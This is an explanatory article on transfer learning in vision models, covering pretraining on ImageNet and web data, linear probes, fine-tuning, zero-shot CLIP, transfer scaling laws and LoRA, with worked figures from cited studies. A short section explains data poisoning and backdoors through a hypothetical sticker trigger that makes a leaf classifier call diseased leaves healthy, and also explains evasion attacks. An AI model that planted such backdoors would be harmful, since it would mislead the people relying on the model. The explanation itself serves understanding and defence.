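# Transfer learning and multimodal training in vision models, and the data they depend on

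## How vision models are trained, reused and tested

Transfer learning in computer vision means building a model for one task from one already trained on another. A developer first trains a network on a large, generic collection of images, a stage called pretraining. Later, a second developer, often at a different organisation, adapts the network to a narrower job such as reading X-rays or sorting fruit. This is usually done by fine-tuning, which means further training some or all of the network on data for that job. Engineers call the earlier data, models and training "upstream", and the new task and the models adapted to it "downstream". In many current systems, the pretraining images come with text, such as captions from web pages. Training on images and text together is a form of multimodal training.

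A developer who adapts an already trained model needs far fewer labelled images than the developer who first trained it. But the adapted model can be affected by whatever the original training data lacked or contained, including anything somebody put there on purpose, even if the second developer never saw that data.

### Weights, labels and loss

A neural network uses a long series of arithmetic operations to turn an image's pixel values into one score for each possible answer. The scores depend on adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. A mid-sized vision model has tens of millions of them. Before training, the weights are random, so the scores are meaningless.

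Supervised training needs labels, the right answers that people have attached to the images. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and a loss function condenses the gap between those probabilities and the label into a single number. For classification the usual loss is cross-entropy. Benabbas, Brahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Plant Disease Diagnosis*, write it as

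L = −Σ y_c log(ŷ_c),

where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other, and ŷ_c is the model's probability for class c. Only one term survives the sum, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the right answer. A ten-class model that guesses evenly puts 0.1 on each class and has a loss of 2.30. At a probability of 0.9 the loss is 0.11. After each batch of images an optimiser calculates which way every weight should move to lower the loss, and moves them all a small step. Training repeats that step thousands or millions of times. (Pretraining can also take its loss from captions, or from the images alone, with no human labels.)

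### Encoders and embeddings

A classifier can be thought of as two parts. The encoder turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image. The head, often a single layer, turns the embedding into scores. The encoder is worth reusing for a new task, but the head is specific to the task it was trained for. For example, a head with 1,000 outputs for household objects and animals can't be used to identify ten leaf diseases.

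Vision encoders come in two main designs. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across the image, so each early calculation covers only a few neighbouring pixels and the same filter applies everywhere. ResNet, a family of CNNs from 2015, is the standard point of comparison. A vision transformer (ViT) uses an architecture from language models. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, 2020) cut the image into square patches and treated each patch as a language model treats a word. An image of height H and width W, cut into patches P pixels on a side, gives N = HW/P² patches. A 224 by 224 image with 16 by 16 patches has 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches.

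Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned layer maps them to a vector, which also has 768 numbers in the common ViT-Base size. The model then adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. The resulting 196 vectors are the image's tokens. The model adds one extra token that doesn't represent any pixels, then passes all the tokens through 12 layers of self-attention, in which every token's vector takes in a weighted mixture of all the others. The extra token's final vector is the embedding of the whole image. ViT-Base has about 86 million weights.

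A CNN is built to treat nearby pixels as related and to detect a pattern wherever it appears in an image. A ViT has to learn most of this from examples, so it needs more training data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained both designs on 1.3 million images, the ViTs did worse than comparable ResNets, which are CNNs. With 303 million images, the ViTs did better.

### ImageNet

Those 1.3 million images were part of ImageNet, the first pretraining set the whole field shared. Its builders took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning, collected candidate pictures from search engines, and paid online workers to check them. By August 2014, it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).

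In research papers, "ImageNet" often means the 1,000-class subset used in an annual competition that began in 2010. This subset has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, according to ImageNet. In 2012 a CNN called AlexNet beat all earlier methods in the competition, and within two years researchers had found that features learned on ImageNet worked well on many other tasks. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) traces this history up to present-day encoders. Pretraining sets have since grown to billions of images, and the 1,000-class subset is now used mainly as a benchmark.

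### Two thousand leaves

Suppose an agricultural group has 2,000 labelled photographs of diseased leaves, in ten classes of 200 each, and wants a model that identifies the disease. It should first set some photographs aside. A common 80/10/10 split gives 1,600 images for training, 200 for validation (comparing settings and deciding when to stop) and 200 for a final test. The group then has three choices if it uses a ViT-Base network.

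Training the ViT from scratch means starting all 86 million weights at random. With more than 50,000 weights per training photograph, the network can fit all 1,600 photographs almost perfectly while learning little that applies to new leaves. ViTs trailed CNNs even on a dataset 800 times as large, so this is the least promising option.

A group that wants to sort photographs into ten classes can freeze a pretrained encoder and train a linear probe, which is a simple classifier on top of the embeddings. Each embedding has 768 numbers, so the probe needs 768 weights and one constant per class, or 768 × 10 + 10 = 7,690 new parameters in total. Because the encoder is frozen, the group can run every photograph through it once, store the embeddings and train the probe on those. *CanViT* (2026) describes this shortcut, which makes the job feasible on an ordinary laptop.

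The group can instead fine-tune the whole model. It removes the old head, attaches a new one with ten outputs, and trains all 86 million weights, starting from their pretrained values. Developers often do this in two steps. *Multi-Scale ViT Inference with Habitat-Fit Priors and kNN Retrieval* (2026), an entry in a plant-identification competition with 7,806 species, first trains only the new head on a frozen encoder, then unfreezes the encoder and trains the whole model for another 30 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images).

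### What the scores measure

All three use the same basic score, top-1 accuracy, which is the share of test images for which the model's highest-scoring class is correct. Top-5 accuracy also counts an image if the correct class is among the five highest. Small differences in the leaf group's scores mean little. With 200 test photographs and a true accuracy of 90%, chance alone can move the result by about four points either way, so 91% and 93% are effectively the same score.

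Linear-probe accuracy measures how well an encoder's embeddings separate the classes without adapting the encoder to the task. It is the usual test of an encoder on its own. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) describes a typical procedure, which trains one linear layer for ten epochs on ImageNet's 1,000 classes at several learning rates (the size of the optimiser's steps) and reports the best result. The accuracy can vary somewhat with how the probe is trained. *CanViT* reports new probes for five of Meta's DINOv3 encoders, and all five matched or exceeded the accuracy that Meta had published for the same frozen weights.

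Fine-tuned accuracy measures the finished model, which is what the leaf group cares about. It is a less informative measure of the encoder, because enough labelled data can make up for a weaker start. In *A100*, Das, Afreen and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a 73-million-weight network on 44 crop-disease classes. Both were pretrained on ImageNet-12K, a subset of about 12 million images, and one was then trained further on 3 million unlabelled farm images. After fine-tuning on all 41,595 training photographs, the ImageNet-only version reached 99.00% accuracy and the farm-trained version 99.02%. Linear probes on the same photographs showed a larger gap, 95.79% against 96.76%. Fine-tuned on only 418 labelled photographs, the ImageNet-only version reached 83.90%.

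Zero-shot classification can identify leaf diseases without training on any leaf photographs, by comparing each image with written descriptions of the classes. The method became standard with CLIP, which was introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) and trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and training moves each image's embedding towards that of its caption. The group writes a sentence for each disease, on the pattern "A photo of a {label}.", and computes ten text embeddings. For each photograph, it then calculates the cosine similarity between the image embedding and each text embedding (how nearly the two point in the same direction) and picks the class with the highest. This is the same arithmetic as a linear probe, except that the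 weights come from sentences instead of labelled leaves. The group still needs labelled photographs to measure how accurate the classifications are.

Zero-shot accuracy depends on the pretraining data and the wording of the prompt as well as on the image encoder. Using the template "A photo of a {label}." instead of the class name alone raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points. In 2021 the best CLIP model reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, which had trained on all 1.28 million labelled images. On most other datasets it scored 10 to 25 points below a linear probe on the same embeddings, and it was weak on specialised material such as satellite images and tumour slides. "Zero-shot" means only that the model trained on no labelled examples of the task. If the task is to classify leaves, for example, CLIP may well have seen thousands of captioned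 leaves in pretraining.

These numbers mean little without knowing what the test images were. Das and colleagues fine-tuned the ImageNet version of their network on two public leaf collections, and it scored 99.96% on PlantVillage but 60.59% on PlantDoc. PlantVillage has 54,000 pictures taken under controlled conditions, while PlantDoc has about 2,300 taken in natural surroundings, many of them from the web. PlantDoc is also much closer in size to the leaf group's own collection.

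A harder test is to train a model on tidy photographs and then test it on pictures from the field. Benabbas and colleagues fine-tuned CNNs and ViTs, pretrained on ImageNet, on 2,152 PlantVillage photographs of potato leaves in three classes, then tested them on 945 pictures from farms and the internet. They scored the models by macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one score per class and then averages those scores, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one. The three CNNs scored between 30 and 34 out of 100, and a ViT-Base scored 61.4. A CLIP model with an image encoder of the same size, given six descriptive sentences per class, scored 66.3 without fine-tuning on leaf photographs.

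The paper concludes that zero-shot models generalise best, but its data don't adequately support this. The ViT's score varied from 57 to 66 across five training runs, so its best run came within a point of CLIP. The ViT also beat CLIP on two other measures in the paper, including the correlation between predicted and true classes (0.59 against 0.49). The collapse in the CNNs' performance is better supported. A group that tested only on a held-out tenth of its own tidy photographs would not have detected it.

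### Tasks beyond a single label

Classification assigns an image to a class. Detection requires the model to draw a box around every instance of every target class. Its score, mean average precision (mAP), penalises both missed objects and spurious boxes. Segmentation assigns a class to each pixel. Its usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the area they cover together, averaged over classes. For the leaf group, detection would find each lesion and segmentation would show how much of the leaf it covers.

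Detection and segmentation both use the embeddings of individual patches, since a single embedding for the whole image contains little information about location. A frozen encoder can be enough for these tasks. Siméoni and colleagues kept DINOv3 frozen and trained only the task-specific parts added on top. They reached 66.1 mAP on COCO, a standard detection benchmark, and 63.0 mIoU on the segmentation benchmark ADE20K, ahead of specialised systems with fine-tuned encoders.

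In visual question answering, a model answers questions about an image, such as "Is the damage on the older leaves?" This requires a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text.

### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning means putting chosen examples into training data to change what the model does. Suppose someone adds thirty photographs of rusted leaves to the group's collection, each with a small blue sticker on the leaf and the label "healthy". The trained model may still recognise ordinary rust but classify any rusted leaf with a blue sticker as healthy. Hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern is called a backdoor, and the pattern is its trigger. Testing the model on photographs without stickers would not reveal this backdoor. An attacker may also poison data simply to make the model worse, without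 creating a backdoor. Someone with access to the weights can plant a backdoor without changing the data.

Accidental bias can look much like a backdoor from the outside. If the group happened to photograph its healthy leaves in a greenhouse and its sick ones in a field, the model may learn to recognise greenhouses, even though nobody chose the photos for that purpose. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, excludes such unintended flaws. It does cover evasion, in which the attacker alters the input to a trained model without interfering with its training. In one well-known case, a model misread doctored stop signs as speed-limit signs. A sticker could be used in either attack, but in a backdoor it works because the model learned to respond to it during training, whereas in evasion the attacker searches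 for a pattern that happens to fool a model nobody has tampered with.

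## What a pretrained model transfers, and how much labelled data it saves

Transfer is the effect of pretraining on a later task. To measure it, researchers train the same network design twice on the same task data, once from pretrained weights and once from random ones. They then compare the two versions' final accuracy, or the number of training steps or labelled images each needs to reach a given score. For the group with 2,000 leaf photographs, the number of labelled images matters most, because labelling each one takes someone's time.

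A gain from pretraining can have three causes. The pretrained encoder may contain features that also help with the new task, such as detectors for edges, textures or shapes. It may give the optimiser a better starting point, with weights whose size and arrangement let training reach a low loss quickly. Or it may suit the low-level statistics of images, such as typical pixel brightness and how often each colour occurs. If the gain comes from reusable features, a developer should choose a model pretrained on data that resembles the task, whereas almost any large image collection could provide a good starting point.

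### Which layers carry over

The first layer of nearly every network trained on photographs learns to respond to edges at various angles and to patches of colour, whatever the task, while the head is specific to one task. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured where the change from general to specific happens. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer CNN on each half. They then copied the first few layers of the A network, froze them, added randomly initialised layers on top and trained the added layers on B. If the resulting network was as accurate on B as one trained entirely on B, the copied features were general.

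The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy slipped at the third and fell further from the fourth onwards, but specialised features explained only part of the fall. As a control, Yosinski and colleagues also copied and froze layers from the B network itself and retrained the rest on B. Accuracy dropped there too, most of all at layers four and five. Neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during the original training, and new upper layers couldn't recover that fit while the lower ones stayed frozen. This lost fit was the main cause of the fall in transfer accuracy at layers three to five, while specialisation was the main cause at layers six and seven. Features also transferred less well when A contained man-made objects and B natural ones.

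Fine-tuning the whole network on B, including the layers copied from A, removed the loss. These networks beat networks trained only on B by 1.6 points on average, and by 2.1 points when at least five layers were copied. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, because networks restarted from B's own layers trained for just as long and hardly improved. B had more than 600,000 labelled images, so pretraining can help even when labels are plentiful.

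### Separating features from a good start

Copying pretrained weights transfers both their learned features and their scale. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) tested the scale without the features, using a starting point called "Mean Var" that replaces each layer's ImageNet-pretrained weights with random ones of the same mean and variance. The model had to identify, from photographs of the retina, eyes with diabetic disease serious enough to need a specialist. The score was AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one, so guessing scores 50%.

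With 10,000 training images, a ResNet-50 reached an AUC of 93.3% from random weights, 94.4% from random weights matched to the mean and variance of the pretrained ones (Mean Var), and 94.8% from the ImageNet weights themselves. Matching the scale of the weights therefore accounted for 1.1 of the 1.5 points gained from pretraining. Raghu and colleagues also compared layers before and after fine-tuning and found meaningful feature reuse only in the lowest two stages of the network. Even there, hand-designed edge filters in the first layer worked as well as the pretrained ones.

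In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) kept the pretrained weights intact and destroyed the shapes in the new task's images by cutting each image into square blocks and shuffling them. Large blocks leave parts of objects recognisable, while one-pixel blocks leave only the set of pixel values. On photographs and clip art, the advantage of pretrained weights shrank as the blocks got smaller, as it would if the network were reusing features. On quick line drawings, which look little like ImageNet photographs, the advantage did not shrink in this way. Pretrained networks also trained at about the same speed at every block size, while randomly initialised networks trained much more slowly as the blocks got smaller.

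Neyshabur and colleagues attribute the remaining benefit to low-level statistics, since a fully shuffled image contains nothing else. But the benefit could also come from well-scaled initial weights, which would speed up training on shuffled images too. Training on shuffled images from the Mean Var initialization would help separate the two explanations.

Pretraining also affects which weights a model ends up with after training. Neyshabur and colleagues took two trained models with weights θ₁ and θ₂ and tested the blends (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂ as λ went from 0 to 1. When both models were fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, the blends worked about as well as the endpoints. When both were trained from scratch, performance collapsed between the endpoints, even if the models had started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned pairs also made similar mistakes, so two developers who start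 from the same public encoder may end up with models that fail on the same photographs. *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2019) had already found that, if the new task resembles the old one, transferred models tend to settle where small changes to the weights do little harm. It linked successful transfer to similarity in the labels as well as the images.

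How much a network reuses its pretrained features depends on the amount of task data. *Transfusion* had suggested that feature reuse plays little part in medical imaging, but *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) found clear signs of it. After fine-tuning, the early layers of a ResNet-50 still closely resembled their pretrained versions, and weights stayed closest to their starting values where pretraining helped most. As the training set grew, the network reused fewer layers, keeping only those closer to the input.

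### Better and larger pretraining

If features matter, a better source model should transfer better. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested 16 CNNs, with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, on 12 other classification datasets. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the new tasks was 0.99 for linear probes and 0.96 after fine-tuning. It was 0.55 when the same architectures were trained from scratch on each task, so part of the relationship comes from better architectures.

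The 0.99 correlation holds only for networks pretrained with the same settings. When Kornblith and colleagues used publicly available weights instead, the correlation for linear probes was no longer statistically significant. They traced the difference to four common training settings, including dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. These settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a percentage point, but together they lowered the accuracy of linear probes by about as much as the gap between the best and worst networks. Fine-tuning mostly removed the effect. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a less reliable guide for a developer who plans to freeze a downloaded encoder than for one who plans to fine-tune it.

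In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) increased the amount of pretraining data by using JFT-300M, a Google collection of 300 million web images in 18,291 categories. An algorithm assigned the labels, and about 20% were wrong. A COCO detector built on a 101-layer ResNet scored 34.3 mAP when the ResNet was pretrained on ImageNet and 36.7 when it was pretrained on JFT-300M. Performance rose with the logarithm of the number of JFT images, so each tenfold increase added a similar amount. Larger networks benefited more, with a gain of about 3 points for a 152-layer ResNet and 1.9 for a 50-layer one.

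Pretraining on more images did not always produce a better detector. Four epochs on 30 million JFT images gave 31.9 mAP, while 150 epochs on ImageNet's 1.28 million images gave 34.5 on the same test. ImageNet had cleaner labels, and the network saw each image far more often.

### When task labels are plentiful

In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) tested whether detectors need pretraining. On COCO's 118,000 training images with an ordinary training schedule, a pretrained ResNet-50 detector scored 40.3 mAP and one trained from scratch scored 36.8. With three times as many steps, the pretrained detector scored 41.1 and the from-scratch one 41.3, so pretraining had saved time without improving the final result. He and colleagues then reduced the number of labelled images.

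| COCO training images | Pretrained (mAP) | From scratch (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

On COCO, training from scratch caught up with pretraining when given 10,000 images, but not when given 3,500. On PASCAL VOC, a smaller detection benchmark, it fell short even with 15,000 images, reaching 77.6 mAP against 82.7 with pretraining. But a VOC image has about 2.3 labelled objects and a COCO image about 7, so the VOC images contain roughly 35,000 labelled objects. That is between the 25,000 or so in 3,500 COCO images and the 70,000 in 10,000. The number of labelled objects therefore seems a better guide than the number of images to whether training from scratch will catch up.

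The amount of labelled data needed for training from scratch to match fine-tuning can be much lower. In the Kornblith experiments, 1,600 photographs of 100 aircraft models, or 16 per class, were enough. On a dataset of 196 car models, fine-tuning reached 93.3% accuracy and training from scratch 92.7%. ImageNet contains more photographs of cars than that dataset but sorts them into just ten classes, so a network can do well in pretraining without learning to tell similar car models apart. Pretraining still saved time, as fine-tuning came close to its best accuracy in about one-seventeenth as many steps as training from scratch across the datasets.

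Pretraining helps on other tasks even with a million labels. Sun and colleagues trained a ResNet on all of ImageNet and got 77.5% accuracy starting from random weights and 79.2% starting from weights pretrained on JFT-300M. The COCO result also reflects the detectors of its time. The best from-scratch detector in the 2018 study reached 50.9 mAP, about 15 points below the recent detector built on DINOv3, although the two also differ in the rest of their design.

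### Effective data transferred

Effective data transferred measures the benefit of pretraining as the extra task data that a network of the same size would need, if trained from scratch, to match the pretrained one. Suppose the leaf group fine-tunes a pretrained model on 1,600 photographs and reaches 92% accuracy, and the same network trained from scratch needs 20,000 photographs to match that. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) The effective data transferred is 20,000 − 1,600 = 18,400 photographs, and pretraining has in effect multiplied the dataset by 20,000 / 1,600 = 12.5. If labelling a photograph takes 30 seconds, pretraining has saved about 150 hours of labelling.

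Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, introduced the measure and fitted a formula to it:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data, and N is the number of weights in the model. The experiments used language models pretrained on ordinary text and fine-tuned on Python code, with data measured in characters. In this setting, k was about 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. The formula applies only when fine-tuning data is scarce, which Hernandez and colleagues define as at most a tenth of what the model would need to come within about 1% of its best possible loss.

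For a model with 40 million weights fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a D_T of about 140 million characters, or 475 times the fine-tuning data. The measured curve for this model puts the ratio nearer 1,000, so the fit is only approximate. With ten times as much Python, D_T rises by half, to about 215 million characters, but the ratio falls to 72. As task data grows, the amount transferred rises slowly and pretraining matters less.

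The constants also depend on how close the source is to the task. When Hernandez and colleagues replaced half of the pretraining text with code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. Pretraining on this mix transferred far more when there was little Python data, but its advantage shrank faster as the amount of Python data grew.

None of these constants apply to photographs, but the retina experiments allow a rough estimate for images. Raghu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 both from scratch and from pretrained weights on samples of several sizes. Interpolating between the from-scratch scores on a logarithmic scale gives roughly the number of images that training from scratch would need to match each pretrained score. The last two columns give these illustrative estimates.

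| Labelled images | Pretrained AUC | From-scratch AUC | Images needed from scratch | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 94.6% | 92.2% | 28,000 | 5.7 |
| 10,000 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 33,000 | 3.3 |
| 50,000 | 95.7% | 95.3% | 79,000 | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 96.0% | 95.9% | 120,000 | 1.2 |

ImageNet pretraining had the same effect as adding roughly 20,000 to 30,000 retina images at every sample size, so the multiplier fell from almost six to nearly one as the sample grew. The pattern in text is similar, with D_T also growing slowly. The last row depends on a difference of 0.1 points, which could easily be noise.

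The estimate holds only for ResNet-50. A CNN about a third its size scored 93.6% from scratch on 5,000 retina images and 93.9% with pretraining. Much of the ResNet-50's benefit from pretraining came from offsetting the disadvantage of training such a large network on so few images. The pretrained ResNet-50 still had the highest score, but a fair estimate of the labels saved would compare it with the best from-scratch network of any size.

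Other researchers have fitted scaling laws directly to vision models, though these laws measure something different. *A Scaling Law for Synthetic-to-Real Transfer* (2021) models the error after fine-tuning as A·n^(−a) + C, where n is the number of computer-generated pretraining images. C, the transfer gap, is the error that would remain no matter how many of these images the developer added. The gap shrank as the pretrained ResNet grew from 18 to 152 layers. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses the same form for text models and concludes that when the gap is large, collecting task data is more cost-effective than adding pretraining data.

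Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, included task data as well. They trained small vision transformers, with 2.5 to 38 million weights, on varying fractions of the pretraining and fine-tuning sets and fitted

E = E∞ + D_p^(−α)/λ_p + M^(−β)/λ_m + D_f^(−γ)/λ_f,

where E is the error rate, E∞ is the error that no amount of scale removes, D_p is pretraining data, M is model size and D_f is fine-tuning data. The Greek letters are fitted constants, separate from those in the text formula. Pretraining data had the largest influence on error and fine-tuning data the smallest.

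This law can't give an effective-data figure, because training from scratch means setting D_p to zero, which makes the second term infinite. Because its terms are added together, the law also implies that no quantity of task labels can make up for too little pretraining, and the COCO detectors trained from scratch contradict that. The law is best read as describing the range that Yang and colleagues tested.

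### Matching the source to the task

Nobody knows exactly how closely two tasks on real images are related, so Mohamud and Brink (2025), in *An empirical study of task and feature correlations*, built images in which they could control the relationship. They trained a network to read the left digit of a side-by-side pair, then reused it with a new output layer to read the right one. The more the left digit revealed about the right, the better the reused network performed. Even when the digits were unrelated, simple networks scored roughly 20% to 70%, depending on the style of the digits, compared with 10% for guessing, because training on the left digit had not fully erased information about the right. For weakly related tasks, keeping only the lower layers and retraining the rest worked better than replacing only the output layer.

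Medical imaging is a practical test of pretraining data, because a hospital can choose between a huge collection of everyday photographs and a smaller medical one. Krones (2026), in *From pre-training to downstream performance*, fine-tuned a small ViT on 75,312 chest X-rays labelled for 14 conditions. The average AUC was 64.8% from random weights and 77.8% from ImageNet weights. An extra round of pretraining on 100,000 unlabelled chest X-rays from another collection raised it to 80.4%. Using the same number of retinal scans instead gave 77.3%, and using chest CT slices gave 76.1%. Chest CT shows the same organs as a chest X-ray, so pretraining on images of the same body part wasn't enough to improve the result. Krones suggests that training on the CT slices made the network lose some of what it had learned from ImageNet.

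A well-matched pretraining dataset can also be much smaller than a general one. The ViT pretrained only on the 100,000 chest X-rays reached 79.7%, ahead of the version pretrained on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights did just as well on this test, at 80.3%. The benefit of matched pretraining was clearer on X-rays from three other collections, where the ViT pretrained on both ImageNet and chest X-rays beat that ResNet by roughly three to six points.

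The scores from random weights probably make pretraining look more valuable than it is. Krones fine-tuned every model for 30 epochs, and the COCO experiments showed that a network trained from scratch can perform badly on a short schedule. Raghu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from ImageNet weights when training on about 223,000 chest X-rays.

The pretraining objective matters as well as the images. *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two models pretrained on prostate MRI scans. One learned by filling in hidden parts of scans, and the other by contrasting small regions, guided by biopsy-confirmed markings of lesions. The study adapted both models to five tasks and measured how far each model's embeddings moved during fine-tuning, with zero meaning no change.

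The fill-in model changed very little when it was trained to correct distorted scans (0.006) but substantially when it was trained to grade suspected cancers (0.80). The contrastive model changed least for outlining lesions (0.005) and most for correcting distortion (0.78). For each model, less change was associated with larger gains over specialised networks (correlation stronger than −0.8). Pretraining barely improved the fill-in model's cancer grading, with a score of 0.634 compared with 0.620 when trained from scratch.

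The pattern is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Each correlation uses only five tasks, and the paper reports identical gains for the two models on grading and outlining, which looks like an error. The models also differ in architecture, training data and fine-tuning method, any of which could affect the results. And a developer can measure the movement only after fine-tuning, which is too late to help choose a model.

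### When pretraining hurts

Pretraining can do harm when a poor second source spoils the benefit of a good first one, as the chest CT result shows. A mismatch between tasks can also reduce accuracy slightly, even when labels are plentiful. ImageNet labels name what is in a picture but not where it is. When He and colleagues counted only COCO boxes that closely fitted their objects, detectors trained from scratch beat pretrained ones by 0.8 to 1.0 points.

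Hernandez and colleagues found a larger effect in text models and called it ossification. Their smallest models, with about a million weights, did better when trained from scratch once there were more than about 100 million characters of Python to train on. Pretrained versions never caught up, even with 10 to 100 times the data that should have brought them close to their best performance. Pretraining may have left the weights in a position from which the optimiser couldn't recover. Hernandez and colleagues had chosen their training settings for models starting from scratch on ordinary text, and they didn't investigate whether other settings would have solved the problem.

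## Fine-tuning methods and what they preserve

A developer who has chosen a pretrained encoder must decide how much of it to change. Changing more lets the model fit the task more closely but risks losing more of what the encoder learned in pretraining. This loss often shows up only on shifted data, meaning images from a different place, camera or style than the training images.

### From a linear probe to full fine-tuning

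A linear probe computes scores y = Wz from the frozen encoder's embedding z, and training adjusts only W. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2025) recommends probes when labels are scarce, because they have few weights to learn. But a probe can't separate classes that the embeddings mix together. In a comparison on medical images, *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) found that the probe used the fewest computational resources and had the lowest AUC, 59.5%.

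*LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation for language models. The method freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and trains a small correction BA, so the layer uses W + BA. For a 768 by 768 layer at rank 8, B is 768 by 8 and A is 8 by 768. Together they hold 8 × (768 + 768) = 12,288 numbers, about 2% of the 589,824 in W. The self-attention layers of a ViT-Base contain 48 matrices of this size, so corrections to all 48 take as many numbers as one original matrix. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model. After training, the developer can add BA to W, so the finished model runs as fast as the original.

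Adapters are small new layers inserted between the existing ones. A typical adapter reduces 768 numbers to a few, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to 768 numbers and adds it to the original 768. The nonlinear step prevents developers from merging an adapter into W, so the adapter slows the finished model a little.

Full fine-tuning changes all 86 million weights. Adam, the usual optimiser, needs a gradient and two running averages for each weight. Together with the weights themselves, these take up about 1.4 GB at four bytes per number, not counting each layer's intermediate results. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains that with LoRA, the optimiser needs this extra storage only for A and B.

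LoRA saves less in practice than its number of trained parameters suggests. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) measured training memory for a ViT-Base with 16 images per batch. A linear probe used 0.5 GB, LoRA 2.3 GB and full fine-tuning 3.2 GB. LoRA trained only a tenth of the weights in this test, but gradients still had to pass through the frozen layers, and each training step took slightly longer than in full fine-tuning.

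The methods also need different learning rates. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, fine-tuned an encoder on six datasets with one labelled image per class. The best rates ranged from 0.000001 to 0.00002 for the encoder and from 0.0005 to 0.01 for the head. The head needs a higher rate because it starts from random weights, while the encoder starts close to a good solution. LoRA and adapters usually take a higher rate than full fine-tuning because they also train new matrices.

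### How full fine-tuning distorts good features

Full fine-tuning often starts with a random head on a good encoder. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, worked out what this does in a simple model that predicts ŷ = vᵀBx, where B is the encoder and v the head. With a squared-error loss and learning rate η, one training example (x, y) changes the encoder by

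ΔB = −2η(ŷ − y) v xᵀ.

The encoder's gradient is the error times the head times the input. At the start, the error is large and the head is random, so the encoder takes large steps in directions that have little to do with the task. Because the gradient also depends on the input, these steps change the embeddings of images like the training images, while an input orthogonal to all of the training images keeps its old embedding. As training continues, the head adjusts to the changed embeddings and no longer fits the unchanged ones.

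To illustrate the effect, suppose an image consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the right answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The pretrained encoder computes x₁ + x₂, so a head that doubles its output would always give the right answer. In every training image, x₂ is zero.

A linear probe learns to double the output and is right on all images. Full fine-tuning, starting from a head of zero, raises the head and the encoder's weight on x₁ together until their product is 2, with the head at about 1.25 and the weight at about 1.60. The weight on x₂ is still 1, so the model multiplies x₂ by 1.25 instead of 2. It fits the training images perfectly but is wrong on any image where x₂ is not zero.

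These figures assume infinitely small steps, so large early gradients can't be the whole problem, and a lower learning rate wouldn't remove it. The problem arises because the head and encoder change together. Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this result for linear networks, in which the error on shifted data persists throughout training, so stopping early doesn't avoid it either.

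In tests on ten kinds of distribution shift, mostly with ResNet-50 encoders, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on data like the training data, and linear probes averaged 82.9%. On shifted data the probes did better, averaging 66.2% against 59.3% for fine-tuning. The gap was largest for models trained on sketches and tested on photographs, paintings and clip art, where fine-tuning reached 55.5% and a probe 79.7%.

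Fine-tuning did better than probing when the shift was slight or the pretrained encoder was weaker. The direct evidence for the mechanism is also less clear-cut than the theory. On one animal dataset, fine-tuning moved the embeddings of familiar images more than those of shifted images, as predicted, but the difference was small (0.0188 versus 0.0167 on average).

### Training the head first

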